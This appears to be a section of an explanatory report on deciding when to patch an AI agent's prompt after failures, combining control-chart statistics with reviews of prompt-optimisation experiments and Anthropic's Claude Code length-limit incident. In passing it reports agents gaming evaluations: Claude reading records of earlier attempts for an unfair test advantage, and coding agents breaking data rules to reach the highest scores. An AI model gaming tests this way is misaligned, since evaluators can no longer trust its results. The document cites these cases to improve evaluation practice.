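A chance lapse, in which the agent ignores a clear instruction it normally follows, gives the least reason to add a line. A line's benefit depends on how often it is relevant and how much it lowers the failure rate when it is. If half of an agent's runs install packages and it picks the wrong tool in 90% of those, a line that fixes the problem prevents 450 mistakes per 1,000 runs. If a rule matters on only 1% of runs and the agent already follows it in 98% of those runs, repeating the rule can prevent at most 0.2 mistakes per 1,000 runs.

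Adding a line may also make the agent less likely to follow the other rules. In Liu and colleagues' test, Sonnet 5.5's compliance with the relevant rules fell from 91% to 5% as the file grew from 40 items to 3,200, an average of 0.027 percentage points per added item. If five other rules apply to a typical run, one more line at that rate causes about 1.4 extra mistakes per 1,000 runs. That is far fewer than the 450 that adding the missing fact would prevent, but seven times the most that repeating the rule could prevent. The harm per line may be much smaller in a short file, or even zero, so repeating the rule might still help a little. Whether to repeat it depends almost entirely on the size of this harm, which hardly affects the case for adding the missing fact.

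Waiting for a second occurrence, as Anthropic suggests, filters out many, but not all, chance lapses. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of relevant runs, a busy team will soon see the mistake again. Liu and colleagues' version of the rule requires the two sightings to fall within a limited number of sessions. Their proof that two is the best number to wait for holds only under certain conditions, including that false alarms are rare enough.

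When a lapse is serious, checking the output is usually better than repeating an instruction. Elder and colleagues added a step that works on the response after the model has written it, which raised compliance by up to 7 points when the prompt had two instructions and up to 4 points when it had ten. If a program can test a rule, such as a ban on editing a particular folder, the developer can block the action outright. The agent may still attempt the edit once in fifty runs, but the edit won't go through.

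## What repeated prompt revision has done in experiments and in deployed products

When a program revises a prompt, researchers can score every version on the same tasks and see which revisions helped. That is hard to do for an instruction file that several people edit by hand while they work. In the experiments with automatic revision, researchers based each revision on anything from every error of one kind in 200 medical notes to the result of a single query. None of these experiments reproduces the habit of patching a working prompt after each failure and keeping every patch, but they show how often a revision helps and what else it changes.

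### Overcorrection in a medical classifier

The widest swings occurred in an experiment that Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Their system, Pythia, writes and revises its own prompts for finding a symptom in patients' notes. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads each note and answers yes or no.

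In each round, Pythia measures two things on 200 development notes. Sensitivity is the share of notes with the symptom that the prompt detects, and specificity is the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly rejects. The system works on whichever is below its threshold, and on sensitivity if both are. The model explains every error of the relevant kind, then combines the explanations into a new prompt. If the new prompt has a lower F1 score than the previous one, Pythia goes back to the previous prompt and uses the failed one as an example of what to avoid. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged notes that really have the symptom. A perfect score is 1.)

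Cagan and colleagues began with prompts that contained only the name of the symptom and ran seven rounds. They scored each version on another 200 notes, the validation set, with these results:

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1 in round 1 | F1 in best round | F1 in round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.44 (round 2) | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.72 (round 1) | 0.60 |
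| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.76 (round 6) | 0.41 |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In rounds 3 and 6 the prompt missed every case, but its accuracy was still 95% to 97%, because answering no for every note would be right 97% of the time.

Brain fog was so rare that a few notes largely determined its scores. For comparison, Cagan and colleagues tried a list of brain-fog terms, which flagged every validation note and had an F1 of 0.058. That score implies that six of the 200 notes were positive, so finding or missing one changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points. A prompt that found one of the six and wrongly flagged one other note would have an F1 of 0.25, and finding a second would raise it to 0.44. Other combinations give the same scores, but the difference between the first round and the best round may be due to a single patient's note.

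Every round used the same six notes, and the model ran at a temperature of 0, so chance alone is very unlikely to have turned six detections into none. The prompts must have led the model to treat the notes differently. But six notes are too few to show precisely how each prompt would do on new ones. With a 95% confidence interval, a prompt that misses all six could still detect up to 46% of brain-fog notes in general, and one that finds all six might detect as few as 54%, so the swing could have been much smaller on a larger set of notes.

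Rarity also can't explain the result for shortness of breath, which appeared in about 46 of the 200 notes. Its F1 fell from 0.76 in round 6 to 0.41 in round 7, so a single revision caused nearly all of the decline. If the experiment had stopped one round earlier, it would have shown a slight improvement. Overall, F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath and by only 17% for chest pain, which was rarer. Cagan and colleagues report that performance fell most for the rarest symptoms, but this is true only of the swings in sensitivity.

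The rarity of brain fog probably also made it harder for Pythia to improve the prompt. The development notes, too, contained about six cases, so Pythia had at most six missed cases to learn from when it tried to raise sensitivity. Those same few notes strongly influenced which revisions it kept.

### Is this the funnel?

Cagan and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which the system's changes to improve specificity went too far and lowered sensitivity. Its changes to recover sensitivity then made the results more unstable, and the swings grew.

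The comparison with the funnel is a loose inference. Under Rule 2, the harm comes from correcting chance errors. A model at a temperature of 0 makes much the same mistakes each time, so Pythia was mostly responding to persistent faults in prompts that needed revision. It was more like the polymer operator whose wrong rule of thumb would have led to adjustments of twice the miss.

If the gain is above 2, a funnel swings more and more widely even without chance error. With a gain of 2.5, a funnel pointing 2 units right of the target would next point 3 units left of it, then 4.5 units right. Nobody has measured the gain of a sentence in a prompt, but Pythia could easily have overshot because it wrote each revision from errors of one kind without analysing errors of the opposite kind in the same round.

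One of the two remedies the researchers tried was a guiding agent that told the system to try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, its best prompt had an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes but 0.00 on the validation notes, so the prompt was fitted to details of the development notes that didn't carry over. The validation F1 was 0.64 for chest pain, which was worse than in the first round but better than in the last, and 0.75 for shortness of breath, the same as in the first round.

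The other remedy was a selector agent, which chose the version with the best F1 on the development notes after all seven rounds had finished. This prevented the collapse, but the agent chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so it did no better than stopping after the first round. It also missed the better brain-fog prompt from round 2. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping old versions, but it doesn't show that making many revisions and then choosing among them produces a better prompt.

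The research group's summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), draws a stronger lesson: "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." It also says the guiding agent intensified the swings, but the paper reports that the agent reduced them on the development notes and worsened overfitting. The paper's account deserves more weight because it gives the scores.

*Improving the Improver* (2026) describes another medical project, an agent that estimates a cancer's stage and a patient's survival from written reports and CT scans. The system that revises the agent is modelled on a PID controller from control engineering, which bases each adjustment on the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. For prompts, the equivalents are an analysis of current failures, a record of earlier trials, and an assessment of risk before and after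 each test. A separate judge then decides whether to adopt the change. The project keeps evidence from both rejected and adopted changes, which could help a system avoid repeating a failed correction.

### A first prompt and a second attempt

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) measured the effect of a single revision. They gave a language model a prompt and ten traces of another model, gpt-oss-20b, answering questions under that prompt. Each trace showed the question, the answer, and whether the answer was right. The first model then revised the prompt for gpt-oss-20b. They repeated this with ten starting prompts and scored every revision on separate test questions.

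On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, revisions by GPT-5.6 Sol raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points and revisions by Claude Opus 5 raised it by 2.0. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the gains were 4.4 and 4.2 points. Revisions by a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to write prompts raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the puzzles and 4.7 on the reasoning problems.

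Regression to the mean can't explain these gains, because the researchers revised every starting prompt, whether or not it had done badly, and tested the revisions on new questions.

A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, wrote the starting prompts, which left room for improvement. When models revised their own prompts, they mostly gained less than 3 points. The exception was Qwen, which gained about 9 points by revising its weak prompts for PlanBench, a test of planning with stacked blocks.

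Most of the benefit came from the first prompt. The two frontier models gained about 7 to 10 points over the plain question on the puzzles and the reasoning problems after writing a prompt from ten traces. A second look at ten traces added much less. The experiment stopped there, so it doesn't show whether further revisions would add anything or make the scores swing as Pythia's did.

A prompt based on real failures can also lower a model's score. Singhal and colleagues tested their trained prompt writer on five other models, using each model's own traces on the puzzles. The prompt writer produced ten prompts per model, each from a different batch of ten traces.

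| Model that used the prompts | Average change | Change with the best of ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 points | not listed here |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 points | +8.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 points | not listed here |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 points | not listed here |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 points | +2.8 points |

The best-of-ten figures overstate how well the prompts perform, because the researchers chose the best one by its test score. Still, the gap between the average and the best prompt for GPT-5 nano shows how much can depend on which ten traces the writer was given and what it happened to write. All the tasks were single questions with answers that a program could check, so the results may not carry over to agents that work in many steps.

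### Passing three examples and failing the rest

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimiser, also called GEPA, that tests each revision before keeping it. GEPA runs a prompt on a small batch of examples and gives a language model the record of each attempt, along with its score and any feedback, such as an error message. The model writes a revised prompt, and GEPA tries it on the same batch. If the score doesn't rise, GEPA drops the revision. Otherwise it tests the revision on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts. At the end it returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

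GEPA, which revises prompts by learning from failures, raised the average score of Qwen3 8B across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9 and that of GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Those models are now old, but Singhal and colleagues also found large gains when they ran GEPA with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the prompts. On JustLogic, a deductive reasoning benchmark, it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 48.4% to 65.5%, more than any other method they tried.

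It takes a lot of testing, though. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per benchmark, mostly to validate revisions. A developer who changes a prompt after one failure and reruns one task skips most of that validation.

GEPA also keeps a pool of prompts and chooses which to revise at random from those that do best on at least one validation example. When Agrawal and colleagues made it always revise the prompt with the best overall score, the average gain on four benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, the resulting prompt scored 30.4%, compared with 36.9% for the original. The original stays in the pool, so the winning prompt must have done at least as well on the validation set. It still did worse on the test questions, so a revision that passes validation can lower performance on new cases.

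*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that a small batch of examples reveals little about whether a revision helps overall. It examined 458 revisions that had improved the score on the three examples that led to them. On the full validation set, 233 scored higher than the prompt they revised, 54 scored the same and 171 scored lower. The size of the improvement on the three examples was almost unrelated to the change on the full set (correlation 0.08).

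Three examples are too few to screen revisions reliably. Suppose a revision lowers the pass rate from 60% to 50%, and all runs are independent. The worse prompt will still pass more of the three examples than the better one about 25% of the time. With 100 examples, this happens about 7% of the time.

Some of the 171 declines may be regression to the mean, because GEPA tends to revise prompts that have scored well on validation examples. But chance may also account for some of the 233 improvements.

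Chen and colleagues compared random batches of examples with batches chosen for large errors, repeated failures and neglected types of task. On a dialogue benchmark, the chosen batches produced better prompts early in the search, but progress then stalled, while prompts revised from random batches kept improving. On competition mathematics, choosing all three examples in each batch by a simple rule led to a final score 1.6 correct answers lower than random batches did. Applying the rule to only one of the three examples reduced the deficit to 0.4.

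Their method therefore replaces at most one example in three. It finished 2.5 points ahead of the random batches in the first dialogue study and no better in two further studies, but it found good prompts sooner in all three. A few well-chosen failures may speed up the search, but the results give little support for revising from failures alone.

GEPA can also revise the programs around a model. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applies GEPA to agents that handle banking requests and command-line tasks. The final version of one command-line agent included changes to both its written guidance and how it ran commands. Changing how an agent runs commands can remove a cause of failure that no change to the prompt would remove.

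### A test on one query

An experiment in *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) comes closer to revising a prompt after a single failure. PROTEA helps developers improve workflows in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. It scores each agent's output, suggests a revised prompt for an agent that did badly, and reruns the workflow. It can also run this process without a person, keeping a revision only if repeated checks show an improvement.

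The researchers let it revise five workflows automatically for three rounds, using one query for each. They had deliberately given the agents minimal prompts. For comparison, they also ran each original workflow three times without changing it.

| Workflow | Average of three unchanged runs | Standard deviation | Best score during revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting web-server logs | 0.307 | 0.029 | 0.648 |
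| Scheduling courses | 0.186 | 0.001 | 0.800 |
| Writing incident tickets | 0.333 | 0.110 | 0.840 |
| Refusing or asking for clarification | 0.208 | 0.027 | 0.390 |
| Solving word problems | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Revised prompts beat the baseline in four of the five workflows. The comparison favours revision because it sets the best revised score against an average of unchanged runs, but the baseline scores vary too little for this to explain the gains. For incident tickets, the three baseline scores had an average of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.110, so none could have been above 0.49, while the best revised score was 0.84. In the other three workflows that improved, the best revised score was also higher than any unchanged run could have been.

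A more serious weakness is that PROTEA revised each workflow for one query and then scored it on the same query. PROTEA rejects prompts that copy the test question, but a prompt can fit that question too closely without copying it. The result shows that revision can fix a particular case when the original prompt says very little, but not how it affects other queries or what it would do to a prompt that already worked well.

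The word-problem workflow never improved because its scoring gave almost no credit for a wrong final answer. PROTEA therefore couldn't detect whether a revision had brought the agents closer to the right one. Pass-or-fail tests of agents have the same limitation.

Kawamura and colleagues also describe two workflows close to commercial use, in which people wrote and approved the revisions. Accuracy in a document-inspection workflow rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. In a recommendation workflow, the share of cases with a suitable item among the top five rose from 30% to 38%. Many of the accepted changes to the inspection workflow made the agents' intermediate outputs more explicit, so the next agent had less to infer, which plausibly improved the system itself. But the researchers report no repeated runs of the original prompts for either workflow, so the smaller gain in particular is hard to separate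 from chance.

The bug-repair experiment by Ye and colleagues also responded to one failure at a time, but its added lessons gave no statistically significant gain over an unchanged retry. This is compatible with PROTEA's result because PROTEA started with prompts that left out a great deal, whereas many of the failed repairs could succeed on another attempt without new information.

### Side effects of general advice

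An experiment on two small models shows how one addition to a prompt can help with some tasks and harm others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three kinds of task, with 30 cases each. In the extraction tasks, the model had to return information in JSON, a strict data format. In the retrieval tasks, it had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The remaining tasks tested whether it followed instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences.

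Commey compared each task's original prompt with four versions that added general advice: a short instruction-following wrapper, a set of generic rules, a full new system prompt, and guidance written to avoid conflict with the task's own requirements. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

| Model and task | Original | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
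|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, retrieval | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, retrieval | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With the generic rules, Qwen passed 18 more extraction cases and 17 fewer retrieval cases. Its total over all three kinds of task only fell from 50 to 48 out of 90, so a team looking only at the total would have missed both effects. With the full system prompt, the total rose to 65 even though the retrieval score fell from 26 to 16. A team could easily have adopted that prompt as an improvement and discovered the missing citations later.

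With the same rules, Llama 3 passed three more retrieval cases, which could easily be chance. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 would be much too large to be chance if the cases were independent, even though it is the worst of the 24 changes in the table. But the cases aren't fully independent, because Commey generated many of them from templates.

The extraction gains also need careful interpretation. The original prompts did badly mainly because the models wrapped the JSON in formatting marks or explanations, which the checks rejected. Telling a model to return only JSON supplies a missing requirement, much like telling a coding agent which package manager a project uses. The retrieval checks tested for citation marks and expected terms, so a lower score doesn't prove that the answers were less truthful.

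Commey ran each case once, wrote the prompts and tests himself, and used models far weaker than those of late 2026. He also added general advice to the prompts instead of responding to particular failures. We can't tell from the experiment how often a real prompt patch has side effects this large, but it shows that they can happen without any change to the model or the tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for an instruction that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. It produced a prompt that mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with the usual instructions on how to format the answer. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, fell from 76% to 10%. Nobody is likely to write such a prompt by accident, but the result shows that a sentence can do harm without conflicting with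 any other instruction.

### A length limit in Claude Code

A side effect of this kind reached users of Claude Code in April 2026. People had been complaining for weeks that the product was getting worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One was an addition to the system prompt that Anthropic supplies to the agent.

Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Among other measures to shorten its output, the company told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and no more than 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, and the company released the change with the new model on 16 April.

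After further complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did. One of the tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the length limit on 20 April and concluded that the limit, combined with other prompt changes, had made the agent's coding worse.

Anthropic was responding to a general tendency of the model, not to one bad reply, and it tested the change before release, but the tests didn't include the kind of work that suffered. The agent uses the text between its actions to work through the task, so a tight limit on length could plausibly interfere with its reasoning, though an effect on the quality of code may have seemed unlikely beforehand.

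It is less clear how much harm the instruction did. A drop of 3% on one test out of many could be chance, since the identical runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared sometimes differed by more. But both models declined, which makes a real effect more likely. A Reddit user claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic's announcement (InfoQ, 2026), but one user's account is weak evidence against the company's own record of the change.

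The length limit also can't have caused the complaints that came before it. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Later that month, the company introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It reversed the first change on 7 April and fixed the bug on 10 April, before adding the length limit.

Anthropic says that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own use and tests didn't at first reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the problems seemed broad and inconsistent. In Deming's terms, these changes were special causes that looked like common ones. Rewriting the prompt in response to the March complaints would have changed the wrong thing, but dismissing the complaints as noise would have left two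 real faults in place.

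## Deciding whether one failure calls for a change

After a failed run, a team can change the prompt, change something else or do nothing. To choose, it needs to know whether failures have become more common, whether the same input fails again, and what kind of failure occurred. If it changes the prompt, it also needs to know whether the new prompt works better than the old one.

Suppose an agent answers customers' emails for a shop. It does 200 runs a week and has failed about 10% of them for months under the same prompt. This week it fails 23 times. In one of those runs, a customer asked it to cancel one order and change the delivery address on another. The agent cancelled the order but ignored the address. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

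### Is the week unusual?

The usual control chart for a failure rate is the p-chart. The University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives its limits as

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the usual failure rate and n is the number of runs. For the shop, that is 0.10 ± 3√(0.10 × 0.90/200), or 3.6% to 16.4%. Any week with 8 to 32 failures is therefore ordinary, and 23 is well inside the limits. If the failure rate never changed, a week would fall outside them about once in 290 weeks.

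These limits assume that runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Reynolds, a statistician at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, calls this the usual assumption for counts of defective items. The emails can vary in difficulty. If each week's emails are drawn at random from the same mix, a run picked at random still has a 10% chance of failing.

Failures that come in groups are a bigger problem. If the shop's emails arrived in batches of five that always passed or failed together, 200 runs would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to about 24%. The team can check for this by calculating the standard deviation of the weekly failure count from its own records. It should be about 4.2 failures if the runs are independent, and a much larger value means the limits are too narrow.

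The failure rate can rise while the weekly count stays inside the limits. If the rate doubled to 20%, the count would pass 32 in about 91% of weeks, but if it rose to 15%, the count would pass 32 in only about 30% of them. A run of weeks above the average is a better sign of a small rise. The chance that eight given weeks all have more than 20 failures is about one in 700 if the rate is still 10%, and about 80% if it has risen to 15%.

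The shop's 23 failures are no reason to think the agent has got worse. But the email with two requests may have exposed a fault that was there all along.

### Does the same input fail again?

The team can rerun that email 20 times under the same prompt. It should leave the original failure out of the count, because it chose the email for that failure. If the email's true failure rate were 10%, about two of the 20 would fail, and the chance of five or more failures would be only about 4%. If all 20 fail, the cause is tied to that input, and the team can be 95% confident that the email's failure rate is above 86%.

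The cause may still lie outside the agent, in which case rewriting the prompt would not address it. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, when a frontier model fails a test task on every one of many attempts, the task or grader is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991…. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

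Each rerun also has to start from a clean copy of the original situation. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading records left by earlier attempts. The shop's agent might do the same if it could see its first reply in the mailbox.

Suppose the email fails 13 of the 20 reruns. Its true failure rate is probably between 41% and 85%, so something about the email makes failure much more likely without making it certain. If the team had rerun it only once, it would have had about a 35% chance of passing, and they might have dismissed a real fault as bad luck.

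If the team reran all 23 failures this way, it would need 460 runs. About one email would reach five failures by chance even if every email had a true failure rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to seven failures would reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

Reading the record of a failed run is quicker than rerunning it but can mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B, at a temperature of 0, tried to add a method to a piece of web software. The first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search", looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued "Let me check", searched a whole directory and succeeded. A developer who saw only the failed run might add a rule about searching more widely, although the unaltered prompt had already produced a wider search.

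One failure is sometimes enough to justify changing the prompt. If the prompt never mentions the policy that the agent got wrong, you can see the omission without rerunning the task 20 times.

### Sorting failures before choosing a fix

Teams often skip this step. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports that practitioners typically respond to each problem they discover by adding a rule to the prompt and quickly checking whether it works, often against an informal list of examples. One practitioner said, "if we could fix it with prompting, we did."

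The shop's team instead collects the 80 failures from the last four weeks and sorts them by type.

| Type of failure | Failures in 800 runs | Share of runs | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored one of several requests | 40 | 5.0% | Patch the prompt, or list the requests in a separate step |
| Order lookup timed out | 18 | 2.3% | Repair the lookup tool |
| Grader rejected a correct reply | 9 | 1.1% | Correct the grader |
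| Other | 13 | 1.6% | None yet |

Ignored requests account for half the failures, so a patch for them might be worthwhile, but even a perfect patch would leave the recorded failure rate at 5%. The timeouts and the grader's mistakes make up another third, and no prompt change is likely to fix them.

*Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, CE-Graph, that automates this kind of sorting. A language model reduces each failure to the step where it happened and a short description of the error. CE-Graph then groups similar failures, picks the largest group and proposes several changes, which may revise a prompt or add or remove a step. It tries each change on a sample from the group and adopts the one that fixes the most failures.

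The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the full system scored 55.9%, compared with 51.3% without the grouping and 49.1% without the trial of each change. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the corresponding scores were 94.3%, 91.5% and 89.8%. Both steps seem to help, although these are single scores without margins of error, and the model, GPT-4o mini, is old.

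Zhang and colleagues also followed a fixed set of initial failures through 20 rounds of revision. CE-Graph repaired steadily more of them, while the results of AFlow, a rival system, fluctuated. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to repairs that broke previously working solutions. But every case had failed at the start, so regression to the mean would produce some of the improvement. The set also can't show whether CE-Graph caused failures on tasks that had passed at the start.

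### How many runs a comparison needs

The team drafts a patch that tells the agent to list every request in an email and deal with each one. The team then has to test whether the patched prompt fails less often than the old one. It should run the old prompt again at the same time as a baseline, because last month's score may reflect a different version of the model.

By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the two versions fail at rates p₁ and p₂ and run on separate sets of tasks, each version needs about

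n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 7.85 comes from the two error rates. To tell 10% from 5%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475)/0.0025, or about 430 runs per version. In live use, that would take the shop more than four weeks in total.

A paired test, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, reduces this number because neither version can look better by getting easier tasks. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation between the two sets of results. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on the same questions. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

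| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs per version, separate tasks | Runs per version, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 9,400 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 310 |
| 10% | 2% | 135 | 105 |

Suppose the team runs each prompt once on the same 200 past emails. The old prompt fails on 20 and the patched one fails on 10. If each prompt had run on a different set of 200 emails, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the emails were the same, and 7 failed under both prompts, 13 only under the old one and 3 only under the patched one. If the patch had no effect, each of the 16 emails whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would arise only about 2% of the time.

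Pairing helps because some emails are harder than others. If every email failed 10% of the time under the old prompt, an email's failure under one version would not help predict its failure under the other. The team would then need more runs to get more precise results, because pairing would not help.

Small tests can still be useful for a new agent. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. This is consistent with the formula, by which a team needs only about 40 runs per version to tell a 60% failure rate from 30%. The same suite would be nearly useless for testing a patch that might improve a mature agent by two percentage points.

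Longer tasks with a finer score don't remove the problem. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to distinguish them reliably. The study compared agents and models rather than prompts, but nothing suggests that small prompt changes are easier to detect.

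### What the suite should contain

A test suite built only from failures can't reveal a patch's side effects. The shop's suite also needs plenty of emails with a single request, to check whether the patched agent starts finding second requests that nobody made. When Anthropic worked on web search for Claude, it learned to test both when Claude should search and when it shouldn't, because tests that only reward searching produce a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic also recommends a regression suite of tasks that the agent already handles and should pass nearly every time.

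In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) likewise say that a test suite's main purpose is to show that a change hasn't made the agent worse overall. They advise tracking pass rates over batches of runs because single runs are noisy. But they also suggest letting a language model revise its own prompt until a failing test passes, with the other tests as a safeguard. If the model stops after one pass, it can end up keeping edits that did nothing. The shop's two-request email passes 35% of the time under the old prompt, so a series of edits with no effect would produce a pass after about three attempts on average.

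Running a large suite for every patch can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, using records from 574 runs of its benchmark. A method that chose questions adaptively estimated the full score to within about one percentage point on average, using 200 questions, or 38.5% of the full set. The team deployed fixed subsets balanced by difficulty instead, because they were simpler to operate. An error of about one point matters little to a team looking for a fall from 10% to 5%, but it could hide a one-point improvement.

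### Why a reused suite becomes misleading

Each time a team keeps a patch because it did well on the test suite, the prompt becomes a little more closely fitted to those tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting and explains that repeated testing leaks information about the benchmark into development decisions.

If the team tests 20 useless patches, each with an independent 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the old prompt, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The team would keep that patch and report an improvement, an error similar to choosing the best score after the fact in the PROTEA comparison. A good score on the same suite becomes weaker evidence of improvement as the team tries more patches.

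Holding back some tasks that nobody looks at while editing the prompt makes the final test fairer, but those tasks can also go out of date. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the results on 2006 flights that no agent had seen. On flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. The shop should therefore keep adding recent emails to its suite, and confirm any patch on emails that arrived after the patch was written.

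*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a team that did this for a marketing assistant before its release. The suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios as the team added cases from real use and balanced them with harder tests, such as attempts to make the assistant invent facts. The success rate stayed above the team's threshold but became harder to sustain, and the paper presents this as a sign that the team wasn't overfitting. This is only weak evidence, because harder new scenarios could hold the score down even if the prompt was overfitted to the old ones.

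A score can also rise because a program broke the rules of the test. In the main part of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data a program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Someone should read the best results as well as the worst before adopting a patch.

### When to roll back

Before it sees any results, the team should decide what would make it withdraw the patch. It should do so if the patched prompt does no better than the baseline on emails with several requests, or if the patch helps with those emails but makes the agent worse at something more important, such as refunds. The three emails that failed only under the patch aren't enough to decide this, but rerunning each one 20 times under both prompts would show whether the patch caused the failures.

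After release, the team checks the patch with the weekly chart. If the failure rate has fallen to 5%, the new limits are 0.4% to 9.6%, or 1 to 19 failures a week. A week with 20 failures, which was ordinary under the old prompt, would now be a reason to investigate. If the patch had no effect, about half of all weeks would have 20 or more failures, so the team would probably find out within two or three weeks.

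A team that rolls back to the old prompt after one bad reply, or after a week with 14 failures, is also tampering, because it is reacting to ordinary variation. Like a dead band, the limits keep the team from adjusting the prompt when the evidence is weak. Commey also recommends recording the version of both the prompt and the model, because restoring last month's prompt won't restore last month's behaviour if the model has changed.

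### Failures too serious to wait for

If the shop's agent refunds $5,000 to the wrong person, the team should contain the damage immediately by limiting what the agent can do, rather than wait four weeks for a significant result. It could make the refund tool reject any payment above $100 unless a staff member approves it, or have a program compare each payment with the order before it is sent. Commey's minimum test suite for agents that use tools includes a review of irreversible and high-stakes actions.

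Such failures are too rare for statistics to help much. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs will happen at the shop about once every five weeks. To be 95% confident that a patch had brought the rate below that level, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a recurrence, which would take 15 weeks. By contrast, the team can test a payment limit in a few minutes by trying to exceed it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system like theirs, which repairs the most common failures first, may overlook rare but catastrophic ones.

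A payment limit doesn't change the agent's other behaviour and works the same way whatever the last result was, so it isn't tampering in Deming's sense. Its drawback is that staff will have to approve some legitimate refunds, and the team should count these.

The team can then judge the prompt separately, using the same reruns and sorting it uses for any other failure. A severe result doesn't necessarily have an unusual cause. The slip that sends $5,000 to the wrong person may be the same one that sends $5. If the team has no way to limit the agent's actions, it may have to add a warning to the prompt immediately or switch the agent off. The warning is only a stopgap, because the agent may ignore it.

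### When a stable 10% is not good enough

Even if the control chart shows a stable process, 20 unhappy customers a week may be too many. Deming recommended redesigning a process that was stable but poor. For an agent, that may mean changing its tools, the model, the whole prompt or how it divides the task.

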